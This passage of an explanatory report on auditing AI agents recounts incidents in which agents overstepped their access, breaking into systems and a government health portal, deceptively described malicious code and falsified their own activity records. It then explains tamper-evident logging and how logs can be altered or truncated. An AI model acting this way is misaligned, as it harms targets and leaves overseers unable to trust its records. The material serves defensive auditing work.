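The extra days made a large difference. On their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a set of 1,196 only on the third visit, which OpenAI had picked with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The Indian Express that the researchers' view of the incident "changed in big ways" and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

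The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the break-in is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the account of the three missed warnings depends on OpenAI's word. That account is credible because it reflects badly on the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that there were only three.

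The researchers also had to judge how far they could trust the records. Some agents had tried to falsify records of their own activity, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because the agents' containers had restarted. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. METR considers it unlikely that they changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

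To check for missing transcripts, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent action that had produced each one. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check takes little work and needs only two records of the same events. It would reveal an agent whose transcript was missing, but not one that had left no trace in either record.

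Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text), far too much for three people to read, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent in the transcript. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous".

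In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no sign that the readers were lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed if they were.

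When investigators also want to understand the agent's reasoning, they can't simply hide its messages from the AI reader, as Anthropic does with its classifier. But they could have one reader judge the events alone and compare its findings with those of a reader that also had the reasoning. AgentSight's second model has the same problem, because half of its input is the agent's conversation with its own model.

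### One hour and 83 days

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar incident that same month. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project. The team ended every run of the test and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The agent's attempts failed, and a human maintainer of the project had refused the code.

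The alert came from a network record that contained almost nothing about the agent's purpose. The alert worked because the people who received it could open the transcripts straight away, understand what was happening and stop the runs.

In Australia, the process took nearly three months. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated data and no patients' medical histories, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

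Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of old agent runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The email was sent 83 days after the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 84, apparently because it uses the US date of the breach, 18 June.

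AISI responded within an hour of the alert, but about three days after the agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. The Australian case is timed from the first such action, so three days is the comparable figure. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts the two cases and credits AISI's monitoring with surfacing the activity quickly, but AISI acknowledges that general monitoring caught the behaviour "after the fact". AISI is now building monitoring that watches each test as it runs and can block actions.

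A gap between three days and 83 is still very large. The agent's owner and the target's owner could each have detected the Australian breach earlier. The portal's logs should have been the best source, because the agent's owner did not keep them and they did not depend on the agent's machine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent got in, so there was probably something to notice. Services Australia nevertheless learned of the breach from the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that without the email, the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese has promised to investigate why the government's systems missed the breach.

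OpenAI had the opposite problem, with far more records than anyone had read. By October its review of past agent activity covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. The review had led the company to notify over 100 organisations. A review like this can find old breaches but can't stop them, because the agent has already finished. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed notifying Services Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

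## What an audit record must contain

A search through old agent runs, like the one OpenAI did, is much easier if every state-changing action leaves one short record of who asked for it, who allowed it and what happened.

### Evidence and debugging telemetry

Most software already produces *telemetry*, the measurements and messages that engineers use to find faults and slow spots. Engineers mainly want to know how a system typically behaves, so they can discard most of this data. A busy service might keep one request in a hundred, overwrite its files every week, drop entries when the logging server is overloaded, or have its telemetry switched off to save money. This does little harm to debugging, because a common fault will soon recur. But if a customer sues over a deletion, a company that keeps a random 1% of requests has a 99% chance of having no record of it.

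An evidence log needs stricter rules. It must include every proposed state-changing action, the company must keep it for a fixed period, and the gate must refuse any action it can't record first. Under the last rule, a full disk on the logging server can stop the agent's work.

Both kinds of log can use the same tools. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a record format for agents and suggest sending the records through a company's existing tracing tools.

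### One complete record

Suppose an engineer named Ruth asks an agent to remove unused tables from the shop's database. The agent reads a page in the company's wiki that lists `customers_old` as unused, and proposes to delete that table. A rule sends the request to a second engineer, Omar, who approves it. That night the billing program fails because it still needed the table. A complete record of the deletion might look like this:

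| Field | Entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `db-cleanup`, configuration 12, using its own credential | Whether this agent, another agent or a nightly script deleted the table |
| Acting for | Ruth, session 5571 | Whether an employee had asked for the work |
| Exact request | `DROP TABLE customers_old` on the production database | Whether the agent ran what Omar approved |
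| Inputs | Ruth's message; wiki page "Unused tables", revision 17; the query that listed all tables, with its result | What information the agent had when it chose this table |
| Policy version | Database rules, version 42 | Whether the gate followed the rules that applied that day |
| Decision and decider | Rule 6 escalated the request; Omar approved it; approval 9031, first use | Who let the deletion run, and whether the agent had used the approval before |
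| Times | Proposed 14:02:11, approved 14:05:40, run 14:05:42 | Whether the approval came before the deletion |
| Outcome | Table deleted, 48,210 rows; snapshot 883 taken at 14:05:41 | Whether the deletion happened, how much was lost and which copy to restore |

The inputs field matters most here because it shows that the agent relied on revision 17 of the wiki page. That revision was two years old, and the billing program had started using the table since then. Without the field, the agent would seem to have guessed. The shop should correct the page, or other agents and people will make the same mistake.

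The harness can supply the request and inputs, the gate the policy version and decision, and the database the outcome. None of the fields should come from the agent's own report. If the database's reply is lost, the outcome should be recorded as "unknown", as it is in KedgeFlow.

### Why refusals belong in the log

An audit record must include refusals as well as approvals. If a log lists 400 approved deletions but leaves out refusals, a reader can't tell whether the agent proposed only sensible deletions or the gate approved everything it received, so the log isn't evidence that the gate works.

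Refusals can also be an early warning. The Australian statistics portal repeatedly refused an OpenAI agent's requests before the agent got in, and such a run of refusals is a good reason to check what an agent is doing. Refusals also help explain later actions. If the gate refuses `DROP TABLE customers_old` at 14:02 and a script empties the same table at 14:04, the two entries together suggest that the agent worked around the refusal, whereas the second alone looks like a routine cleanup.

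The log should also include requests that were refused and requests that expired because nobody answered. Some of these may have been legitimate, and the people who maintain the rules need to see them. If half of the expired requests lapse at weekends, adding a reviewer would help more than adding a rule.

Even this leaves out things the agent should have done but didn't. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of coding agents in which neglected duties, such as a check the agent was supposed to run, outnumbered forbidden actions. To find such an omission, an investigator needs a record of the duties that applied at the time.

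### Changes inside the harness

A complete log of tool calls can still omit the cause of a failure. The harness can only give a model a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session it replaces older messages with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Suppose Ruth had begun with "leave anything that billing uses", and the summary left that out. The record of the deletion would show a sensible request that a person approved. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

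They identify eight points at which the harness moves information, including compaction, writing to long-term memory, passing work to another agent and rolling back to an earlier state. At each point, their harness would write a record in the same format:

- the type of transfer, the session, the step and the time
- the component that acted, the person responsible, and any approval with the number of times it has been used
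- where each input came from and how far to trust it
- the same information for each output
- the checks that ran and their results, including any user constraints still in force
- for actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the saved states involved

Shah and Kathrotia tested the format on 240 runs, half of them with one of six kinds of planted fault. The full records were enough to locate the faulty step in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone and 10.8% for ordinary traces in the style of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard. The ordinary traces also led to false alarms in 35% of the harmless runs, because they held no lasting record of approvals, while the full records led to none.

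The gap is so large partly because Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields. One planted fault was a rollback that left old data in the model server's cache, and their format has a field for exactly that. The test shows that the fields are enough to find these faults, but not how common such faults are in practice. It is more useful for judging the value of each field. When they removed the fields for the origins of inputs and outputs, the success rate fell from 98.3% to 48.3%, a bigger drop than for any other group they removed.

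### Missing approvals and timestamps

Shah and Kathrotia also cite *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), which found that three published collections of recorded agent runs rarely include approvals and never include real timestamps. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of 483 in STAC and 2 of 571 in R-Judge.

These are security benchmarks, however, and their recordings are weak evidence about the logs that companies keep. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so they have no opportunity to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same search on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark whose rules require the agent to ask before it changes anything. The user gave permission before a change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%).

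Audit rules can flag legitimate actions when the log lacks a field they depend on. Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules of the form "an agent may not send money unless someone has approved it" and checked recorded runs against them. The AgentDojo logs contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, legitimate or not. They caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

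Information about inputs helped distinguish attacks from harmless runs. In one attack, an email tells a banking agent to pay a stranger. The agent makes the same three calls as it would for a genuine invoice, and only the origin of the account number differs. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks in the banking runs and flagged 44% of harmless runs. When the rule ignored transfers to payees who already appeared in the account data, those figures fell to 70% and 24%, but there were only 25 harmless runs.

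An attacker can exploit this exception by planting a line that looks like an account entry. One such line made the rule accept 94% of the payees it had previously flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting a payee only if it came from the reply to a lookup that the agent had actually made. The inputs field should therefore use the harness's own record to identify the tool call that returned each piece of information, because text in the agent's input can give a false origin.

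They propose their own twelve-field record. It adds the state before and after each action, which the example above covers only partly. But it has no field for the policy version or for a refusal, so it would be a poor basis for judging the gate.

### Finding the faulty step

An evidence log makes the deletion easy to find, but working out which earlier step led to it is harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this from a log, and is the source of the 14.2% figure that Shah and Kathrotia cite. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by teams of agents trying to answer research questions. For each failure, three experts marked the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. The marking took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

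Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the step with the error was right only 14.2%.

Newer scores are much higher. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first turns each log into a map of which steps used which earlier results. With Claude Opus 5, this method found the faulty step in 55.2% of failures from automatically assembled teams and 29.3% of those from a team that people had designed, or about 47% overall. Using only the raw log, the same model found the faulty step in 46.4% of failures from the automatically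 assembled teams, so better models probably account for most of the progress since 2025.

Long logs remain a problem. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reached a similar 46.7% on Who&When with the correct answers to the research questions supplied. They reached only 23.6% without such answers on a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps.

Higher scores than these usually come from tests on planted errors. In *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small trained program found 90.9% of planted errors in one benchmark but only 27.1% of natural errors in another. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains why planted errors can be so easy to find. In two of the systems with planted errors, a simple classifier that read each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of them. It could not compare a step with the rest of the run, so it must have relied on the wording of the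 planted steps. A company choosing a tool to analyse its logs should ask for results on natural failures.

The contents of a log also affect how easily faults can be found. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with full inputs and details of each system's setup. A model found the faulty step in 30% of these failures when given all of this information, and in 17% when given only the agents' outputs.

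An explanation drawn from a log is partly a guess about cause, even when it's correct. The record of Ruth's request shows that the agent read the wiki page before it proposed the deletion, but it might have chosen that table anyway because of its name. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that such claims need an experiment: restore the agent to the same saved state, change only the suspected cause and let it continue. For Ruth's agent, that would mean removing `customers_old` from the wiki page and rerunning the task several times, because a model's responses can vary. This is possible only if the harness saved the agent's state and the record identifies the saved copy. The experiment is worth the effort after a serious failure, but for most everyday mistakes it's enough to correct the page.

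### What the law and official guidance require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I. The article now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

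Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Other laws can change either period. Whitenack's *EU AI Act compliance audit log* says the delay to 2027 and 2028 covers all the high-risk obligations, which would include these two articles. Guides that say the obligations start on 2 August 2026 are out of date.

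These duties are binding, but only on providers and deployers of high-risk systems. An agent that rejects job applicants would normally be covered, while one that cleans up a shop's database probably would not. The Act is also much less specific than the table above. Article 12 requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result. For other systems, a company could presumably comply without recording the policy version or the exact request.

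Official security advice covers more agents but is not binding. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance recommends detailed logging by default, including which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. It says that agents should have no write access to logs and that any request to delete a log should require a person's approval. It also advises organisations to prioritise reviewing actions that a person refused, which requires recording those actions.

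One of its examples shows why deletion needs its own rule. An employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad write access and does both, although the employee has no authority over those logs.

### Personal data and secrets in the log

The detail that makes an audit log useful can also make it dangerous. A support agent's inputs include customers' names, addresses and complaints, and its commands may contain passwords. The log collects all of this in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could read it.

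Passwords and keys are the easiest to deal with, because an investigator only needs to know which key the agent used. The harness can write "credential 17" and leave out the key itself. It must do this before storing the record, since a secret removed later may survive in backups.

Personal details are harder to handle, because removing them may remove the evidence. If an agent emailed the wrong customer, a log with every address blacked out won't show the mistake. One compromise is to store a *hash*, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the text. The same address always gives the same hash, so an investigator can check whether two records concern the same customer without reading the address.

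An ordinary hash does little to protect a value that can be guessed. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that hashes a billion a second can try them all in ten seconds. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose protecting identifiers in the records with *keyed hashes*, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Text that a reviewer must read, such as the exact command, would go into a separate store with encryption or restricted access. The short record would hold only a pointer to that text and a hash.

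This arrangement also lets the shop delete the full text after, for example, six months and keep the short records for several years. If a customer later produced the original email, the shop could still check it against the stored hash. The short records should still count as personal data, because they name people like Ruth and Omar and the shop holds the key to the hashes.

Audit records should be kept long enough to review a breach that is recorded late. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Australian breach, so a 30-day limit would have left nothing to review. An agent's long-term memory may require a longer period. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the messages behind a stored memory for as long as the memory exists, so that people can trace where it came from. If privacy law requires the shop to delete those messages sooner, it is safest to delete the memory too.

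Storage is a smaller concern. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, records averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand. Writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. The full text takes more space, and screenshots from agents that operate a web browser can add gigabytes to a long run. Screenshots may also show whatever else was on the screen, so it makes sense to crop them or black out personal details before storage.

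## How a log reveals that it has been altered

An audit record can settle a dispute only if nobody has changed it since the system wrote it. Suppose Omar, who approved the deletion of `customers_old`, also administers the server that stores the shop's log. After the billing program fails, he replaces his name with Ruth's in the record of the approval. The edited file looks as orderly as the original. Hashes and digital signatures can expose such an edit if someone other than Omar holds the right piece of information.

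### Hashes and signatures

A hash, the fixed-length fingerprint that can stand in for personal details in a log, can also reveal an edit. SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, always produces 32 bytes, and changing a single comma in the text produces an unrelated hash. In practice, nobody can find two different texts with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take around 2^128 attempts, or about 10^22 years at a billion attempts a second. Anyone who noted the hash of Omar's original record can therefore detect the edit, even without a copy of the record.

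A digital signature relies on two linked keys that the signer generates. The signer keeps one private and uses it to sign texts, and publishes the other so that anyone can check that the private key's holder signed exactly this text. A keyed hash does a similar job with a single secret key. But anyone who can check a keyed hash can also make one, so it can't show an outsider which of the two parties sharing the key wrote a record.

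A signature stops people without the private key from forging a record. It doesn't stop Omar if the key is on the server he administers, because he can use it to sign an edited record. Signing each record separately also doesn't protect the log as a whole, because the other signatures stay valid when a record is deleted.

### A chain of five records

A *hash chain* ties each record to all the earlier ones. The system computes h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1)), where H is the hash function, h_i is the hash stored with record *i*, and h_0 is a fixed starting value such as zero. For the deletion, the chain might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

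| i | Record | h_(i-1) | h_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes `DROP TABLE customers_old` | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 2 | Rule 6 escalates the request | 8c1f | 27ba |
| 3 | Omar approves the request | 27ba | d94e |
| 4 | System takes snapshot 883 | d94e | 50c3 |
| 5 | Database deletes the table, 48,210 rows | 50c3 | f6a8 |

To check a record, an auditor hashes it together with the previous record's stored hash and compares the result with the record's own stored hash. When Omar changes the third record to name Ruth, the result no longer matches the stored d94e, so the check fails. He can overwrite d94e with the new value, but then the fourth record's check fails, because the system computed that record's stored hash, 50c3, from d94e. Each stored hash he overwrites makes the next record's check fail, until he reaches the end of the log.

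| What Omar changes | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 | Last hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 3 | Fails | Passes | Passes | f6a8 |
| Record 3 and h_3 | Passes | Fails | Passes | f6a8 |
| Record 3, h_3 and h_4 | Passes | Passes | Fails | f6a8 |
| Record 3, h_3, h_4 and h_5 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Different |

After the last repair, the log passes every internal check. The only remaining sign of the edit is that the final hash is no longer f6a8, which an auditor can notice only with a copy of the old hash.

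The idea goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which proposed a way to prove when someone wrote a document. Haber and Stornetta used the example of an inventor's laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert a page later. In their scheme, a time-stamping service receives a document's hash and returns a signed certificate that includes details of the previous certificate. The service can't back-date a document, because other customers already hold the certificates from the earlier date. Haber and Stornetta thought the only remaining attack was to create a fake chain of certificates so long that even the most suspicious checker would give up before reaching the end.

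### Rewriting the log or cutting off its end

Outsiders usually don't hold any part of an agent's log, so it is easy to fake the whole log. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) found that writing one chained record took about 48 microseconds. At that speed, someone could replace a chain of a million records in under a minute.

AEGIS, the gate in the harness, keeps its audit log as a hash chain. It hashes each record together with the previous hash using SHA-256 and signs it with the agent's own key. Yuan and colleagues write that any later change to an entry invalidates the chain. This is true if whoever makes the change can edit the database but lacks the signing keys. Someone with both could rebuild the log. A copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would reveal this, but their description of the audit layer doesn't include one. A chain also doesn't help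 if the whole log is deleted. The attack in the paper's main example contains `DROP TABLE audit_log`, which would delete the chain if that table held it.

Deleting the last records takes even less work than rewriting them. If Omar deletes records 3 to 5, the first two still form an intact chain, and the log appears to show a request that nobody answered.

One remedy is to keep a key where the person who controls the log can't reach it. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a machine that an attacker might take over, such as an electronic wallet or a server that records network traffic. At the start, the machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each record, it uses the current key to compute a keyed hash, then hashes that key to produce the next one and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives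 after the fourth record finds the key for the fifth, but can't work backwards to the earlier keys, because nobody can reverse the hash function. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log.

This method protects old records from a later intruder, but not from an owner who planned to cheat from the beginning. Omar could have saved the first key before the log had any records. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the method also can't protect anything the machine writes after an attacker takes over.

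One logging method ends a properly closed log with a special entry that an intruder can't forge at an earlier position, so a shortened log looks suspicious. But the closing entry is also missing if the machine crashes. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) discusses attackers who exploit this by tampering with the log and then crashing the machine on purpose.

The other remedy is a *checkpoint*, a short signed statement of the log's name, its number of records and its latest hash. The system sends each checkpoint to someone else immediately after making it. If an auditor holds a checkpoint that reads "5 records, f6a8", Omar can't rewrite the log without changing the hash or shorten it without changing the count. The count also tells the auditor which record the hash belongs to, so the auditor can distinguish a log that has grown since then from one that somebody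 has altered.

Omar could still show the auditor a genuine older checkpoint from when the log had two records. The auditor should therefore get checkpoints from whoever stored them and expect them on a fixed schedule, so that a missing one is noticeable.

Records written after the latest checkpoint remain exposed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a gate for robots controlled by a language model, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk settings and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, protect an agent's long-term memory in a similar way. Their checkpoints cover both the length of the memory log and the counters that limit how many risky actions the agent may take, so an attacker can't reset the counters unnoticed.

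Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer adds on a log of 10,000 records, trying each kind of tampering at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last record because each entry in their format stores only the hash of the entry before it, so no entry stored the last record's hash. The simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute the later hashes, which made the tampering easier to detect. When the attacker instead produced a second, internally valid log that branched off from the first, the chain detected none of the ten attempts. Comparing the log with hashes published outside the system detected all ten.

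### Finding one record among a million

To check a single record in a chain against a checkpoint, an auditor has to process everything between the two. In a log of a million records this is slow, and it may expose other customers' data. A *Merkle tree* avoids the problem by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, and so on until a single hash, the *root*, covers the whole log. In this tree of seven records, each label stands for the hash that covers those records:

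```
               1-7
            /       \
        1-4           5-7
       /   \         /   \
    1-2     3-4    5-6     7
    / \     / \    / \
   1   2   3   4  5   6
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the record and three hashes, 4, 1-2 and 5-7. The auditor hashes record 3 and combines the result with hash 4 to get 3-4. Combining 3-4 with 1-2 gives 1-4, and combining 1-4 with 5-7 gives the root. If this root matches the one in the checkpoint, the record is in the log at that position. The three hashes are called an *inclusion proof*, and they let the auditor check record 3 without reading the other six records.

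The proof for one record grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of a million records (about 2^20), the proof therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compared a chain with the paper's own tree structure on a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log might take 800 megabytes of data with the chain, but took 3 kilobytes with the tree.

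They also used the tree to prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor has a checkpoint from when the log had four records, with hash 1-4 as its root, and receives a new checkpoint for seven. The shop sends the hash 5-7 as a *consistency proof*. If combining it with the old root gives the new root, the first four records haven't changed. If Omar had altered record 3, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and he couldn't find a value for the right half that combines with the old root to give the new one. The proof takes four hashes if the old checkpoint covered three records, because three don't fill a complete branch of the tree. For a log of a million records, it takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

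Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, uses both kinds of proof for the certificates that browsers rely on to recognise genuine websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes the system's tree as essentially the one that Crosby and Wallach proposed. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

Developers have started to reuse the design for agents. *Right to History* (2026) applies it to the actions an agent takes on a computer. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the complete record of an agent's session, adds a timestamp from a trusted service and enters the result in a Merkle tree. Like most of these systems, it applies established cryptography to a new kind of record.

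These proofs protect a log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular record can alter it without being caught. In their design, whoever submits an event receives a new checkpoint and must pass it to the auditors immediately. The operator then can't know which checkpoints an auditor will later compare.

### Witnesses

An operator can also keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. A regulator might receive a version in which Omar approved the deletion, and a customer one in which Ruth did. Each version has its own checkpoints, and every inclusion and consistency proof verifies against them. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that Certificate Transparency doesn't solve this problem by itself, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

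The usual solution is a *witness*, an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it received from a log. When a new one arrives, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof is valid. According to *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, readers can require signatures from several witnesses before they trust a log. Suppose there are five witnesses and every reader requires signatures from at least three. Any two groups of three share a member, so the operator could show the regulator and the customer different logs only if at least one witness was willing to sign both. The witnesses don't need to see the records, which may be confidential, because a checkpoint contains only a name, a number and a hash.

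A newspaper can also serve as a witness, because its publisher can't recall every printed copy. Surety, a company that has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, prints its current hash in the New York Times. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has photographs of Haber holding the newspaper with the hash circled in red.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. At the fees they assumed, publishing one hash for every 100 records would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They consider using a blockchain worthwhile mainly when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. If the organisations did agree on one, an ordinary transparency log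 or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

### The record that nobody wrote

None of these measures can reveal an action that never entered the log. In one version of a day, the agent deletes two tables with approval and the harness records both deletions. In another version of the same day, the agent also deletes a third table without approval and the harness doesn't record it. The log is identical in both versions, as are its hashes, its signatures and the checkpoints that the witnesses signed. Any test that uses only this material must therefore give the same answer for both versions, and if that answer is "every deletion had approval", it is wrong about the second.

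Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this argument into a proof. It assumes that the agent's operators may leave actions out of their log and that no independent record shows the omission. Under those conditions, no test can confirm that every action followed the rules without risking a wrong answer, however strong the cryptography is. A hash or signature can show how one piece of data relates to another, but an unlogged action leaves no data to check. Numbering the records would reveal a removed record by the gap it leaves, but not an action that was never recorded, because it never received a number.

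Special hardware can make omissions harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway inside a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had switched off or modified the recorder. The agent might still reach a tool without going through the gateway, and someone might steal the hardware's key. The only way to find an omission is to compare the log with a record from another source.

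A vendor who advertises "complete and tamper-proof" logs makes two claims, and a hash chain supports at most the claim that they are tamper-proof. Zhao advises buyers to ask which record of the agent's actions the agent doesn't write itself.

### Write-once storage

With tamper evidence, Omar can still change the log, but someone will probably find out. To prevent the change, the shop needs storage that lets users add new data but not overwrite or delete old data. Schneier and Kelsey list recordable CDs, write-once disks and paper printouts, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Many cloud storage services now offer a software version, which prevents a file from being deleted until a date the customer has set.

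If someone tries to edit a log on write-once storage, the edit fails and the original survives. With a hash chain and outside checkpoints, the edit succeeds, but an auditor may detect it later. The original text may still be lost, because nobody can reconstruct a text from its hash.

Write-once storage requires trust in the device and in whoever configured it. In slides about their work, Crosby and Wallach object that the security of such products depends on their correct operation. A copy of the log doesn't show a customer whether the original storage allowed changes. With an inclusion proof and a checkpoint from a witness, the customer can check the copy without trusting the shop's storage.

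Write-once storage can also conflict with privacy law, which may require erasing someone's data before the storage allows it. The gateway *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the contents of its records. To erase someone's data, it clears the encrypted contents but leaves the rows in place, so the chain stays unbroken.

The two methods work well together because write-once storage preserves the text and the checkpoints let outsiders verify it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company that only needs to audit itself.

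### Unaltered is not the same as true

If the harness writes "Omar approves the request" when Omar was on holiday, a hash chain or a write-once disk will preserve that false statement. John Kelsey wrote, in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that cryptographic logs work only if the machine writes true entries in the first place.

Dai, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Hearsay* (2026) with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, which was correct because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

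A log can mislead even when nobody has acted dishonestly. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call in each reply. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software were missing replies, either for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument. In the case they describe, every entry was accurate, and a hash chain over the log would have passed every check.

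## Why each control needs the other two

Dai and colleagues noticed SWE-agent's missing replies only because they kept a second record outside the harness. Gates and logs need the same kind of outside check. The argument for combining a gate, independent monitoring and an evidence log has five steps:

1. A gate checks only the actions that pass through it.
2. A log written by the gate contains only what reached the gate.
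3. A change made by another route is therefore missing from both, and only observation from outside can reveal it.
4. Observation comes after the change, which is too late if nobody can undo it, so the gate is still necessary.
5. Without a kept record, neither the gate nor the monitoring can later convince anyone who wasn't there.

Each step faces a serious objection, and some of the objections are partly right.

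### Are narrow credentials enough?

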